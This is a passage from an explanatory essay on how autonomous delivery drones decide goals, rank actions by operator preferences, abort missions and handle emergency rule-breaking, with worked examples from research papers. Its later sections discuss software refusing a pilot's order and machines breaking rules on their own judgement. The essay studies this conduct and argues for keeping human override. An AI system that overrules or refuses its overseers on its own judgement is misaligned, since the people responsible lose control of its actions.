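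The software searches for the most valuable set of goals that the remaining actions can achieve within the new budget. It also checks that those actions still work together, since a drone cannot release a load it never picked up. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Del Toro and colleagues took 266 plans from standard test problems and cut the budget to 25, 50 or 75% of what the original plan used. Their best method still found the optimal reduction every time within 30 minutes, even for plans with more than 3,000 actions. A general oversubscription planner solved between 154 and 169 of them when the goals had different values. These tests ran on a server with 30 gigabytes of memory, but a drone with a handful of deliveries has a far smaller problem to solve.

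The relief drone's approved plan consists of three round trips, and the software would delete the first. The method would help less if the drone flew a loop through all three villages. The approved plan would then contain no direct leg from the first village to the third, so a drone that skipped the stop at the second would still have to fly there. An operator who wants the drone to be able to bypass a village has to include the shortcuts in the plan and get them approved too.

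### Ranking actions by the operator's preferences

The drone must also weigh deliveries against risk and energy. Khannoussi, Olteanu and colleagues designed a decision engine for this in *Integrating operators’ preferences into decisions of unmanned aerial vehicles*. They assume that an operator will trust an autonomous drone if its decisions match the operator's priorities, so they modelled the engine on how a human operator works. In their view, operators make decisions only when an event prompts them to, and then break the problem into smaller questions, such as which route each option would involve.

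The engine has two layers. The first monitors the mission for events such as heavy rain, a breakdown, a new obstacle or a risk that crosses a threshold. Khannoussi and colleagues leave open exactly which events should count. When such an event occurs, the second layer lists possible high-level actions, such as continuing, skipping a waypoint, circling, returning to base or landing. A separate module calculates a route for each. The engine then rates every action on four criteria: the energy left afterwards, the risk to the drone, the risk to people and buildings, and the progress of the mission.

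To rank the actions, it uses the Simple Ranking Method using Reference Profiles (SRMP). Comparing actions directly by majority can go round in circles: x may beat y on most criteria, y may beat z, and z may beat x. SRMP avoids this by comparing each action with fixed benchmarks, called reference profiles. A profile contains one level for each criterion, for example "medium risk, 50% energy left, 60% of the mission done". The score of action a against profile p is

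s(a, p) = the sum of the weights wⱼ of all criteria j on which a is at least as good as p.

The engine chooses the action that scores highest against the first profile. If actions tie, it compares how they score against the second profile, and so on.

Khannoussi and colleagues give an example with three actions and three criteria, where each criterion has a weight of 1/3. The actions might be landing (x), circling (y) and skipping a waypoint (z).

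| | Risk | Energy left | Mission progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action x | Low | 80% | 20% |
| Action y | High | 55% | 90% |
| Action z | Medium | 20% | 50% |
| Profile 1 | High | 35% | 40% |
| Profile 2 | Low | 70% | 80% |

Profile 1 marks the line between insufficient and fair, and profile 2 the line between fair and good. The scores are:

| Action | Criteria on which it meets profile 1 | Score | Criteria on which it meets profile 2 | Score |
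|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Risk, energy | 2/3 | Risk, energy | 2/3 |
| y | Risk, energy, progress | 1 | Progress | 1/3 |
| z | Risk, progress | 2/3 | None | 0 |

Comparing the actions with profile 1 puts y first and leaves x and z tied. Profile 2 breaks the tie in favour of x, so the ranking is y, x, z. An operator can check the reasons in plain words. Action y ranks first because it has no insufficient rating, while x makes too little progress and z leaves too little energy. Action x ranks above z because it is rated good on risk and energy, and z has no good ratings.

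The order of the profiles matters as much as the weights. If the engine applied profile 2 first, x (landing) would win with 2/3 against 1/3 for y (circling). The paper's printed table swaps the labels of the two profiles by mistake, so anyone who followed the table rather than the calculation would land the drone instead of letting it circle.

SRMP also ignores how far an action lies above or below a benchmark. If y left 34% of the energy instead of 55%, it would just miss profile 1 on that criterion. All three actions would then tie at 2/3, and profile 2 would make x the winner. At 35%, y would still win, so a difference of one percentage point, perhaps within the battery gauge's error, would decide whether the drone stays in the air.

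The method also doesn't rule out any action. In the example, the winning action carries a high risk, which is acceptable under the operator's first profile. An action with an even higher risk would lose only a third of its score. Any plan that breaks a hard constraint must therefore be removed before the ranking starts. Nagarajan and colleagues do this during plan generation.

### Finding out what the operator wants

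Few operators could write down their profiles and weights, since they would first have to understand the method well. Khannoussi and colleagues ask them simpler questions before the mission. The software shows the operator two actions with their ratings, and the operator says which is better or that they are equally good. The software turns each answer into a condition, looks for profiles and weights that fit all the answers so far, and selects another pair. It gives priority to pairs that the current model ranks as equal, or can separate only with the last profile, because those answers should be the most informative.

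The team tested this with simulated operators, which were randomly generated SRMP models that answered the questions. After each answer, they compared how the learned model and the simulated operator ranked 5,000 actions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With three criteria and two profiles, the method needed about 48 questions to reach a tau of 0.9, compared with about 72 when it picked the pairs at random. Khannoussi, Benabbou and colleagues later improved the choice of questions for the case where only the weights are unknown (*Incremental elicitation of the criteria weights of SRMP*, 2021).

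Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.9 means that the model still puts one pair of actions in twenty in the wrong order. Forty-eight questions are also a lot for a busy operator, and a drone that weighs four criteria would probably need more. Real people would be harder to learn from than the simulated ones, who never contradicted themselves and whose preferences always had the form the software was designed to find.

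In a second simulation, Khannoussi and colleagues tested how much an operator's preferences change a flight. A model of the Watchkeeper, a military drone made by Thales, had to photograph nine waypoints. It missed the pictures at waypoints 1, 5 and 6, but could circle to try again. The first operator cared mainly about finishing the mission, and the second gave equal weight to all four criteria. With the first operator's preferences, the drone circled at all three waypoints and completed the mission. With the second operator's preferences, it made no second attempt at 5 and 6, because flying over the same ground again carried too much risk, and it skipped waypoint 6.

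The weights explain the first result. Mission progress had a weight of 0.7 and the other three criteria 0.1 each, so any action that met the benchmark for progress beat any action that did not, even one that was better on the other three criteria. An operator who answers a series of harmless-looking questions may not realise that the answers produce such a rule. This is a good reason for operators to validate the model and its consequences before the flight, as Khannoussi and colleagues recommend.

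### Preferences that do not fit the day

A more basic objection is that an operator who answers questions in advance does not know what will happen later. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, describe a realistic search for a missing backpacker in the mountains of Colorado. Unexpected snow and high winds the day before suggest that he may have sheltered on ground protected from the west. Another team is already searching the northern valley, so the drone should take the southern one. No general list of preferences would contain either fact. Ray and colleagues conclude that past incidents cannot by themselves determine where to search, and that a "fully autonomous" teammate that does not collaborate well would be a burden.

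They propose collecting the preferences quickly at the start of the mission. A rescuer sketches areas on a map, marks places to visit or avoid, and adds phrases such as "Go north of the neighborhood". The software combines this with data on trails and tree cover to estimate how much each part of the map matters, and a planner can use the estimates to steer the drone. Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried it on a scenario covering 39 square kilometres. The software matched their priorities at least as well as an established learning method did, with about a tenth of the data and computing time. The experts found it easy to use but thought more training would help before real operations.

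This is better evidence than a test with simulated operators, and it considerably weakens the objection for searches. A rescuer who has just heard the briefing can tell the drone what matters today. But the method needs that person at the start, and again whenever the situation changes in a way the sketch does not cover. It therefore supports giving the aircraft fresh instructions more than letting it decide without them.

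It also matters whose preferences the software learns. Khannoussi and colleagues ask only the operator. The operator's answers can determine how the software chooses among the options the other parties have left open, but the operator cannot waive a customer requirement or a rule.

### Few flights so far

Almost all the evidence for onboard goal decisions comes from simulation, including the tests by Gunetti, by MahmoudZadeh and colleagues, and by Khannoussi and colleagues. Khannoussi's team planned to work with real operators before putting its decision engine into a real drone. Nagarajan and colleagues have yet to build their full system. They plan flight tests and expect to see behaviour nobody designed, because the combined parts can produce effects that none produces alone. Automatic forced landings have been tested in flight, but choosing where to glide after an engine failure is a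 tactical response, so those tests provide little evidence about whether a drone can choose well between two villages.

Simulation is a reasonable place to start, because a wrong decision does no damage and researchers can repeat the same storm a thousand times. It can show that a method runs fast enough and applies the preferences it was given, but not that the sensors will deliver the right ratings or that the operator will still agree with the choice after seeing the result.

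The argument from lost link also has a gap. Nagarajan and colleagues write that losing contact with the operator should not be critical for a highly autonomous drone, but that the drone needs a lasting connection to the services that report weather, traffic and closures unless its own sensors can supply all of that information. A fault that cuts off the pilot may cut off these services too. The drone would then have to weigh its goals using outdated information, which was the reason for not leaving the decision to the pilot. Separate radios and networks would reduce this risk but add weight and expense.

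*Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* suggests a compromise in which the aircraft would choose between onboard and remote reasoning according to what the task allows, and keep a tested fast route for urgent decisions. If one pilot were supervising five drones, each could send her its ranking of possible actions and wait as long as that was safe. Her choice would stand if she answered, but if she was still on the telephone about another drone, the aircraft would carry out the action it ranked highest.

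### What the aircraft would choose on the way to B

The drone loses its link to the pilot at 10:50, but a separate connection to the traffic service still works. The service reports that the airspace over the motorway is closed and should reopen at 11:10. At 10:58, the drone is just short of the closed zone and has 92 minutes of flying time left.

Plan generation discards the direct crossing because it would break a hard constraint, which leaves four options. Before the flight, the operator set two profiles with equal weights for the three criteria. The "acceptable" profile is medium weather risk, 30 minutes of flying time left on landing, and delivery of the medicines to B by noon. The "good" profile is low weather risk, 60 minutes of flying time left, and the same deadline.

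| Option | Weather risk | Minutes left on landing | At B by noon? | Score, acceptable | Score, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, cross at 11:10, land at B at 11:52 | Medium | 38 | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| Go round, land at B at 11:58 | High | 32 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Divert to C | Low | 72 | No | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Return to A | Low | 64 | No | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The drone circles and reports its choice to the traffic service so that controllers know what to expect. The contingency table would also have made it circle, but only until 11:08. This drone can wait two more minutes, as the pilot would have done, without a call to the police.

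At 11:04 a new forecast shows the storm closer. The wind on the way to B should stay just within the drone's limit, but the risk of waiting rises to high. Going round would now take until 12:04 and leave only 26 minutes, so it fails every criterion. The other three options tie at 2/3 against the acceptable profile. C scores 2/3 against the good profile, while waiting and returning to A score 1/3 each, so the drone flies to C.

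Giving up on B is defensible, but choosing C over A is not. The engine chooses C because returning to A would leave 58 minutes of flying time instead of the 60 in the profile. The clinic would much rather have its medicines at A, where a van could collect them, than at C. The engine doesn't account for this because nobody included it among the criteria. A pilot would probably have thought of it, and the operator can add it before the next flight.

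If the fault at 10:50 had also cut off the traffic service, the drone would have ranked the direct crossing first, based on an outdated map. To cover that case, the operator still needs the fixed rule against crossing the motorway without a recent clearance.

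## When to give up the mission: the value of delivery against the risk of loss

The decision engine that abandoned B when the storm moved closer did not factor in the aircraft's price or whether the cargo was insulin or shoes. An operator that can put a monetary value on both the aircraft and the cargo can compare continuing with aborting directly.

### The abort inequality

Let V be the value of completing the delivery, p the chance of completing it if the flight continues, and L the cost of losing the aircraft. The aircraft survives with probability s₁ if it continues and s₂ if it aborts. If an aborted delivery has no value, the expected results are:

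- continue: pV − (1 − s₁)L
- abort: −(1 − s₂)L

The first is larger than the second when

pV > (s₂ − s₁)L.

The left side is the expected value of the delivery, and the right side is the expected cost of the extra risk to the aircraft.

Suppose that in the storm p is 0.95, L is $20,000, s₁ is 0.97 and s₂ is 0.99. Continuing then adds an expected loss of 0.02 × $20,000 = $400, so the drone should continue only if V is above $400 / 0.95, or about $421. It should abandon a parcel worth $400 (expected value $380) but continue with a medical delivery worth $5,000 (expected value $4,750). A drone with a fixed return-home threshold would make the same decision on both flights.

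The result depends on a small difference between two estimates. If s₁ were 0.96, the threshold for V would be $632, and if it were 0.98, $211. Few operators know a drone's chance of surviving a particular storm to within one percentage point. Better estimates are possible for some hazards. *Safe to Fly?*, by Taye, Coursey and colleagues, addresses how to judge during a flight whether a delivery drone can still complete its mission, using a model of the battery. For a parcel worth about $400, the inequality gives little guidance, but the medical delivery should continue even if p and s₁ were both 0.80.

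The inequality also applies only to a final choice, but a drone that continues now can often abort later. Suppose a forecast due in ten minutes will show whether the storm is passing or building, and both are equally likely. If it is passing, p and s₁ will both be 0.99. If it is building, they will be 0.91 and 0.95, so the averages are the same as before. The survival chance is 0.985 if the drone turns back after ten minutes, compared with 0.99 if it turns back now. With the $400 parcel on board, aborting now costs $200 on average, and continuing to the end whatever the forecast costs $220. Flying on for ten minutes and aborting only if the storm is building costs $52, so the drone should not yet give up even the $400 parcel.

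### Fewer landing sites, or a second flight

Nagarajan and colleagues count reachable landing sites in a plan's favour. These sites affect the inequality by changing the chances of survival. In the table, p stays at 0.95 and s₁ at 0.97.

| Situation | s₂ | Continue if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the ground | 1.00 | $632 |
| In the air, with C in reach | 0.99 | $421 |
| C has closed, and A is far behind | 0.975 | $105 |
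| The storm has also reached A | 0.96 | Any value, even with an empty hold |

Delivering a $500 parcel does not justify taking off into this storm, but it does justify flying on if the drone is already in the air when the storm arrives, because turning back is also risky. Aborting protects the aircraft only if it has somewhere safe to go, so the operator should decide whether to continue before the drone passes the last point from which it can reach C.

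Operators may also retry an aborted delivery. According to *What happens after a drone delivery is aborted*, a help page from the drone delivery company Zipline, the order returns to the store and goes out on the next available aircraft. The customer pays nothing extra but gets no guaranteed arrival time.

Let W be the expected net value of a second flight. If a second flight is possible only after an abort, the drone should continue when

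pV > (s₂ − s₁)L + s₂W.

Suppose the medicines are worth $5,000 if they arrive by noon, and the storm will have passed by the afternoon, when p and the chance of survival would both be 0.99. If the medicines would still be worth $4,800 in the afternoon, W is 0.99 × 4,800 − 0.01 × 20,000 = $4,552. The right side is then about $4,906, which exceeds the $4,750 on the left, so the drone should turn back. If they would be worth only $3,000, the right side falls to about $3,142, and the drone should continue. The two sides are equal when the delay reduces the medicines' value by about $360. When a second flight is possible, the operator mainly needs to know what the delay would cost the clinic.

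### Mission abort policies

In reliability engineering, a mission abort policy is a rule for giving up a mission to save the system. Research on such rules goes back to the Apollo programme, but most of it dates from 2018 or later. Typically, the system measures some sign of damage, and researchers look for the abort threshold that minimises expected losses or best balances mission success and system survival.

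The newest models drop some of the usual simplifications. *Minimizing expected losses in multi-component missions with task reduction and abort options* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) lets delivery drones reduce their task mid-flight instead of either completing it or contributing nothing. *Optimal aborting and performance policy in resource constrained missions* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2026) lets the cost of a failure vary between phases of the mission. *An optimal joint maintenance and mission abort policy* (2026) combines repair and abort decisions for a surveillance drone. *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2025) allows for a detector that misses some damaging events and reports some that never happened.

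*Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) also focuses on unreliable signals. It assigns one cost to a failed mission and another to a lost system, which correspond to V and L. In its model, a mission succeeds only if the aircraft also gets home, so p equals s₁. Comparing aborting now with flying on to the end then reduces to the abort inequality, though the full method also allows for aborting later.

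In the example, a drone flies 25 minutes to a power line in the mountains and inspects it for 135 minutes. Every minute, a monitoring system shows a green or red light. The light is wrongly red 26% of the time when the drone is healthy and wrongly green 10% of the time when it is defective. If the chance of a defect starts at 5%, one red light raises it to about 15%, two in a row to 38%, and three to 68%. The software therefore bases its decision on the whole sequence of lights.

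The best policy changes during the mission. Early on, the drone should abort if it is probably defective. Near the end, it should always continue, because little of the mission remains. In between, there can be a stage at which it should abort if its condition is moderately bad but continue if it is about to fail. Sun and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive, but a drone close to failure would probably crash on the way home too, so aborting would give up the mission without saving the aircraft.

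In 10,000 simulated flights, this policy completed 68% of missions and lost 19% of the aircraft. Four simpler methods cost 5 to 8% more, or 12 to 16% more when the time from defect to failure was less regular. The team made failures far more common than in reality so that the differences would show. The results are useful for comparing policies but do not indicate how often real drones crash.

*Multi-attempt missions with multiple rescue options* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) models a drone that carries three containers 120 kilometres. Pulses of electromagnetic interference from sources such as power lines and phone masts hit the drone about five times an hour and gradually wear out its protective filter. The policy sets the number of pulses after which the drone must turn back, and the part of the flight in which this rule applies. The aircraft and its cargo are worth 130 units. With a penalty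 of 100 for a failed mission, the drone should turn back at the first pulse in the first half of the flight. With a penalty of 700 and two attempts, it should do so only in the first fifth of the first flight, and never on the second.

The drone can fly home as it came, or drop one or more containers so that it can fly faster and at a higher altitude, where there is less interference. In a comparison with a more expensive aircraft, removing the option to drop containers made aborting less useful. In one case, the period in which the drone should turn back shrank from the first 40% of the flight to the first 30%. The closure of C had the same effect.

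*Optimal system loading and aborting in additive multi-attempt missions* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) considers an aircraft that delivers goods over several flights. When undelivered goods carried a high penalty and several flights were allowed, the first flights had light loads and could be aborted early. The last flight took the most risk, with a heavier load and no option to abort. An aircraft is worth more to the mission when it might still make several more deliveries than when it is on its final flight.

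Both delivery studies also contain cases in which flying has a higher expected loss than staying on the ground. With a penalty of 100, the best policy for the container drone has an expected loss of 110.9, compared with 100 for not flying. In the other study, the lowest penalty gives an expected loss of 300.3, compared with 300 for not flying. These policies determine when to turn back but cannot cancel the first flight, so an operator also needs to compare the two losses before take-off.

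Some operators may prefer to set a minimum chance of survival instead of putting a price on the aircraft. *A new self-adaptive mission aborting policy* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) sets such a minimum for a ten-minute delivery flight on which the rate of interference is uncertain. Under a simple policy, the aircraft aborts if the first pulse of interference comes too early. An adaptive policy also takes into account the gap between the first two pulses, since a short gap suggests a dangerous area.

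| Required chance of survival at the highest interference rate | Average chance of delivery, simple policy | Average chance of delivery, adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| 0.88 | 0.916 | 0.927 |
| 0.89 | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| 0.90 | 0.851 | 0.864 |
| 0.91 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

The adaptive policy helps a little, but the required chance of survival matters much more. Under the adaptive policy, raising that requirement from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the chance of delivery by about four percentage points. An operator who accepts that exchange values the aircraft at roughly four deliveries. Any minimum chance of survival implies such a value, even if nobody has stated it. The estimate of four is only approximate, because the survival figures are for the worst case and the delivery figures are averages.

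Earlier studies used simpler signs of trouble. *Designing mission abort strategies based on early-warning information* (2020) uses warning signals to minimise the economic loss of a power-line inspection. *Gamma process based optimal mission abort policy* (Qiu and Cui, 2019) compares aborting when wear passes a threshold with aborting when the system has been defective for too long. *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2018) studies a policy of aborting after a set number of damaging events. All three use an uncrewed aircraft as their example.

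### Why people on the ground are usually not in the sum

None of the three delivery models from 2024 includes a penalty for harming people on the ground, although two of them let the drone drop cargo in flight. In the model with three containers, the penalty for each one dropped is 6 units, wherever it lands.

The aviation authority usually applies a hard limit on harm to people when it approves a flight, and the operator may weigh the value of a delivery against the risk of losing the aircraft only within that limit. Nagarajan and colleagues note that even operators of humanitarian flights need to show that the drone does not put people on the ground at additional risk. Companies also build the limit into the aircraft. Amazon, for example, says its delivery drones use sensors to scan for people, animals and obstacles before choosing a spot for an unplanned landing.

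An operator could instead put a price on the harm. Let h₁ and h₂ be the chances of killing someone on the ground if the drone continues or aborts, and H the price of a death. The drone should then continue only if

pV > (s₂ − s₁)L + (h₁ − h₂)H.

US government agencies value each prevented death at roughly $10 million or more when they assess safety rules, so let H be $10 million. In the storm, continuing raises the chance of a crash by two percentage points. Over farmland, where perhaps one crash in 2,000 would kill someone, this adds $100 to the right side and raises the threshold for V from $421 to $526. Over a traffic jam, where one crash in 20 might kill someone, it adds $10,000 and raises the threshold to about $10,950, so the drone should abandon even the medical delivery.

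This calculation rightly makes the drone more cautious where more people are at risk. But a drone carrying $20,000 of cargo would still cross the traffic jam and expose the motorists to an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a death. They gain nothing from the delivery and have not agreed to the risk, and neither the customer nor the operator can accept it for them. Because H is so large, the threshold is also very sensitive to the estimated chance that a crash kills someone. It would almost double if that chance were one in ten instead of one in 20, and deadly drone crashes are too rare for anyone to know such figures well.

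A limit on risk is easier for an authority to check than a penalty for risk but, like the risk thresholds in a rulebook, it treats all routes within it as equally good, even if one is ten times as dangerous as another. Using both is probably best. The software discards every plan above the legal limit, then uses the penalty to favour the safer of the remaining plans. The limit must also cover aborting, since a drone that turns back over a town may endanger more people than one that flies on over the sea.

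### Who says what a delivery is worth

The operator can look up the price of a drone, but not the value of a delivery. Sun and colleagues call the cost of a failed mission "more subjective" than the cost of a lost aircraft. They set both at 2,000 and then test other values. When the two costs are equal, completing the mission is better than aborting unless it would more than halve the aircraft's chance of survival. Whoever sets the cost of a failed mission therefore largely decides how much risk the drone will take.

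The customer knows best what the delivery is worth, but the operator pays for the aircraft. If the operator counts only its delivery fee, say $30, the drone should turn back whenever continuing would lower its chance of survival by more than about 0.14 percentage points. The clinic would lose medicines worth $5,000 to spare the operator a small risk. A contract could correct this by making the operator compensate the clinic for a failed delivery. That would give the operator a reason to continue, but also to charge more or refuse bookings in doubtful weather.

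The operator could also ask customers to state the value of a delivery when they order. If entering a higher value costs them nothing, they have a reason to exaggerate. Someone waiting for $100 shoes could enter $5,000, and the drone would fly on through the storm. This would gain the customer $95 on average and cost the operator $400 on average. Once enough customers had learned to do this, the software could no longer use the stated values to tell an order of shoes from an order of insulin.

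Verified priority classes would make exaggeration harder. An operator might have separate classes for emergency medicine, routine medical supplies and shopping, each with a fixed value for V. Only registered hospitals and clinics could use the emergency class, a clinician would have to confirm the urgency, and the operator would check a sample of orders afterwards. But orders in the same class can differ in urgency. Insulin for a patient with a week's supply left would be in the same class as insulin for a patient with none, unless someone at the clinic recorded the difference.

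An extra charge could separate such cases without an inspector. In the storm, the operator could offer to continue for an extra $421, payable only on delivery. With a 95% chance of delivery, this would bring in about $400 on average, which would cover the extra risk to the aircraft. A customer whose parcel is worth $400 would decline, and one whose medicines are worth $5,000 would accept.

The charge depends on the weather, so customers would need to state beforehand the most they would pay. If the charge was below that maximum, the drone would continue and the customer would pay the charge, not the maximum. Customers would gain nothing by misstating their maximum, because overstating it could make them pay more than the delivery was worth and understating it could lose them a delivery worth paying for.

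However, charges reflect what people can pay as well as what they need. A poor clinic might set a lower maximum for insulin than a law firm would for a contract. The operator also estimates the risks on which the charge is based, so it could exaggerate the danger to collect more. And the nurse who enters the maximum may not be spending her own money. So verified classes seem better suited to medical and relief flights, and charges to ordinary commerce.

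With either method, the operator needs a value for V before take-off, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a new one. The clinic should also state what the medicines would be worth at two o'clock, since that may determine whether the drone turns back.

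## Whether a machine may break a rule in an emergency

A clinic cannot pay to have its medicines flown through closed airspace, but US law lets pilots depart from the operating rules when an emergency requires it. It is unclear who holds that power when no person is able to use it.

### The pilot's emergency power

The power to break a rule in an emergency comes from 14 CFR 91.3, a section of the US aviation regulations. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. "In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action", the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Afterwards, the pilot must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one. According to FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015),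 a chapter of its manual for pilots, a pilot who uses this power to depart from an air traffic control clearance must tell controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance.

A pilot with smoke in the cockpit can break a rule to turn towards the nearest runway and explain later. But the problem must require immediate action, and a pilot who has to cross one closed zone to reach a runway may not cross a second to reach a more convenient one. The law leaves these on-the-spot judgements to the pilot, not the operator.

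The Code of Federal Regulations exempts small drones that fly under Part 107 from most of Part 91, but Part 107 gives their remote pilots an equivalent emergency power. The cargo drone on its way to B is too heavy for Part 107, so in the United States its remote pilot would rely on section 91.3. If the radio link fails, she still has that power but cannot use it.

### An engine failure beside the closed zone

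Suppose the drone is circling short of the motorway at 11:03, 400 metres above the ground, when its engine stops. The link to the pilot has already failed, but the traffic service still works. The drone can glide about 4 kilometres, for less than three minutes. A, B and C are out of reach. The only place to land is a meadow 400 metres inside the closed zone and 2 kilometres from the accident, where the rescue helicopters are working. The rest of the ground within reach is part of a small town.

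The pilot of a crewed aircraft would head for the meadow, and few people would blame her, because the lives on board depend on it. Nobody is on board the drone, so the only good reason for it to enter the closed airspace is to protect the people of the town. If there were an empty field outside the zone, the drone could crash there without harming anyone and would not need to enter.

### Who could authorise the landing

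Blanks and colleagues ask whether a pilot could configure a drone in advance to break a rule in an emergency. Before take-off, the pilot might allow the drone to land inside closed airspace if its engine fails, it cannot reach empty ground elsewhere and no aircraft is within a kilometre of its path. The drone could then glide to a meadow inside the closed airspace, and a person could report the breach afterwards.

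But section 91.3 gives her the power during an emergency, and there is no emergency when she configures the drone. She also has to approve a whole class of breaches without knowing the reason for each closure. The setting that works at the motorway could send the drone into a firing range. If one of the operator's engineers chooses the setting, the pilot has not made the decision.

Alternatively, Blanks and colleagues suggest that the operator could write such actions into the operations specification that the aviation authority approves. The landing would then follow the rules instead of breaking them. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) cites a similar US regulation, which allows emergency landings at military airfields without prior authorisation. Programmers can also express such exceptions in the language used in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*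 (2025), which lets one policy override another in stated circumstances.

An authority can consult the police and helicopter operators before it approves a procedure, and crews can learn what to expect. However, the official approves it in advance, without knowing what will be happening above the motorway on a given day. The people who close the airspace have that information, so they could state in their digital notice whether a drone may enter in an emergency, and from which side. This would help only if the helicopter crews also received a warning that the drone was coming.

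A third possibility is to let the machine decide for itself when to break a rule. It can't currently hold the pilot's emergency power, because US regulations define the pilot in command as a person. Blanks and colleagues ask whether that power is inherently human, and whether technology is mature enough to detect an emergency and judge when to depart from the rules.

Developers can at least give software the right questions to consider. In *PAVE* (2026), simulated people run by language models consider whether breaking a rule is necessary and proportionate, and whether they have alternatives. The instructions include worked examples for crossing at a red light. Escaping a severe nearby fire gets a legitimacy score of 92, while being in a hurry gets 12. These cases are easy because nearly everyone would agree on them. At the motorway, the software would have to compare a danger to helicopter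 crews with a danger to people in the town, using whatever positions the traffic service had.

The strictest rule bars all drones from closed airspace, even in an emergency. Helicopter crews could then concentrate on the accident without looking out for drones that had permission to be there. Where a drone can reach empty ground, following this rule would at worst destroy the drone. In this case, the drone would come down on the town, which is hard to defend.

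The operator could prevent most such cases by having the drone circle, when the airspace closes, somewhere from which it can always glide to empty ground outside the zone. For the remaining emergencies, an approved procedure combined with a notice from the people on the scene seems the best of the four answers, because it involves both the authority that made the rule and someone who knows why the airspace is closed.

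### When the software refuses

If the link were working, the pilot could order the drone to the meadow, and the software might refuse. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that machines should sometimes refuse orders but must give reasons, and that people should be able to override some refusals. It argues that a person may make a machine break a norm if she understands that the machine will do so and accepts liability. One of its examples is a passenger who needs to get to hospital and forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn.

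Their answer depends on why the machine refuses. A user may override a machine that refuses because an action is illegal, but not one that refuses because the action would endanger other people, since those people have not consented to the risk. If the action would damage only the machine, the user may override the machine in an emergency.

This distinction does not work for the motorway landing, which is illegal because the airspace is closed to protect the helicopter crews. The pilot can overrule the software if its reason is the law, but not if its reason is the crews' safety. Stopping her from overruling it would also conflict with section 91.3, which makes her the final authority even when other people are at risk. She may know that the helicopters have just landed. With less than three minutes left, the software should warn her and let her confirm the order, although this means accepting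 that she may be wrong.

### Breaking the less serious rule

Dennis, Fisher and Slavkovik have worked on this problem for more than a decade. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes Ethan, a prototype agent for uncrewed aircraft. The researchers note that people expect a human pilot to disregard the rules of the air if necessary to save a life, and they want software that can do the same in a way regulators can check.

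Ethan's normal plans all obey the rules of the air. It considers other plans only if no normal plan left applies, or if those it has tried have failed. It then gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The designers have ranked these concerns by seriousness, and Ethan prefers the plan whose most serious concern ranks lowest. If two plans tie, it prefers the one that might violate fewer concerns of that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

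In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site. A higher number means a more serious concern:

| Landing site | Concerns the plan might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
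| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

Ethan chooses the road because the field with people raises the most serious concern and the field with power lines also raises a concern of rank 3. Every option breaks the low-flying rule, so that rule does not affect the choice.

In another scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. Ethan then breaks the rule and turns left, because a breach of the rules of the air has rank 2 and the possible collisions have ranks 3 and 4. When the other aircraft matches that turn too, Ethan returns to base.

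Dennis and colleagues tested this second scenario by model checking, in which a program checks every possible course of events in a model. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. They proved that whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated a concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as serious. The model had only 54 states, and each proof took less than half a minute. The team wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario and left open whether the method would work on larger problems.

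*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extends their earlier work, but it proves only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the agent wrongly believes that a field is empty, it can land on people and still satisfy the property the team proved.

A correct proof that an agent follows its ranking also doesn't show that the ranking is right. The code printed for a third scenario, a brake failure on a runway, lists the ranks in reverse. By the paper's definition, an agent that followed those ranks perfectly would continue straight towards a crewed aircraft instead of turning off and hitting some runway lights.

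Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a fault that is harder to spot. They programmed a smart home to switch on the lights and evacuate people if there was a fire at night. One of its ethical rules prohibited using anything bad as a means to something good. The program counted the lights as slightly bad because they used electricity, and people needed the lights to find their way out, so it ruled out the evacuation, even though each part of the model had looked reasonable. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval from the people affected is not enough, and that designers should also test the rules on specific scenarios. For the aircraft, they checked every combination of four possible landing sites to confirm, for example, that it would use a public road only if no empty field was available.

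For the engine failure at the motorway, a designer might rank a collision with a crewed aircraft at 4, harm to people on the ground at 3, entering closed airspace at 2 and damage to the drone at 1. Ethan would then choose the meadow over the town. But if the planner also labelled the meadow with a possible helicopter collision, Ethan would choose the town, even if the chance of that collision were one in a million and the drone were almost certain to hit a house. This is because Ethan checks only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or severe the violation would be. The rulebooks described earlier can measure the size of a violation, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

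### Closed airspace as a cost

Tekaslan and Atkins do measure the extent of a breach. Their software plans a glide to a runway for a Cessna 182, a small crewed aircraft, whose engine has failed near Washington, D.C. The area is crowded with airline routes, helicopter corridors and no-fly zones. The planner does not treat a no-fly zone as a wall. For each second of flight, it adds a cost of

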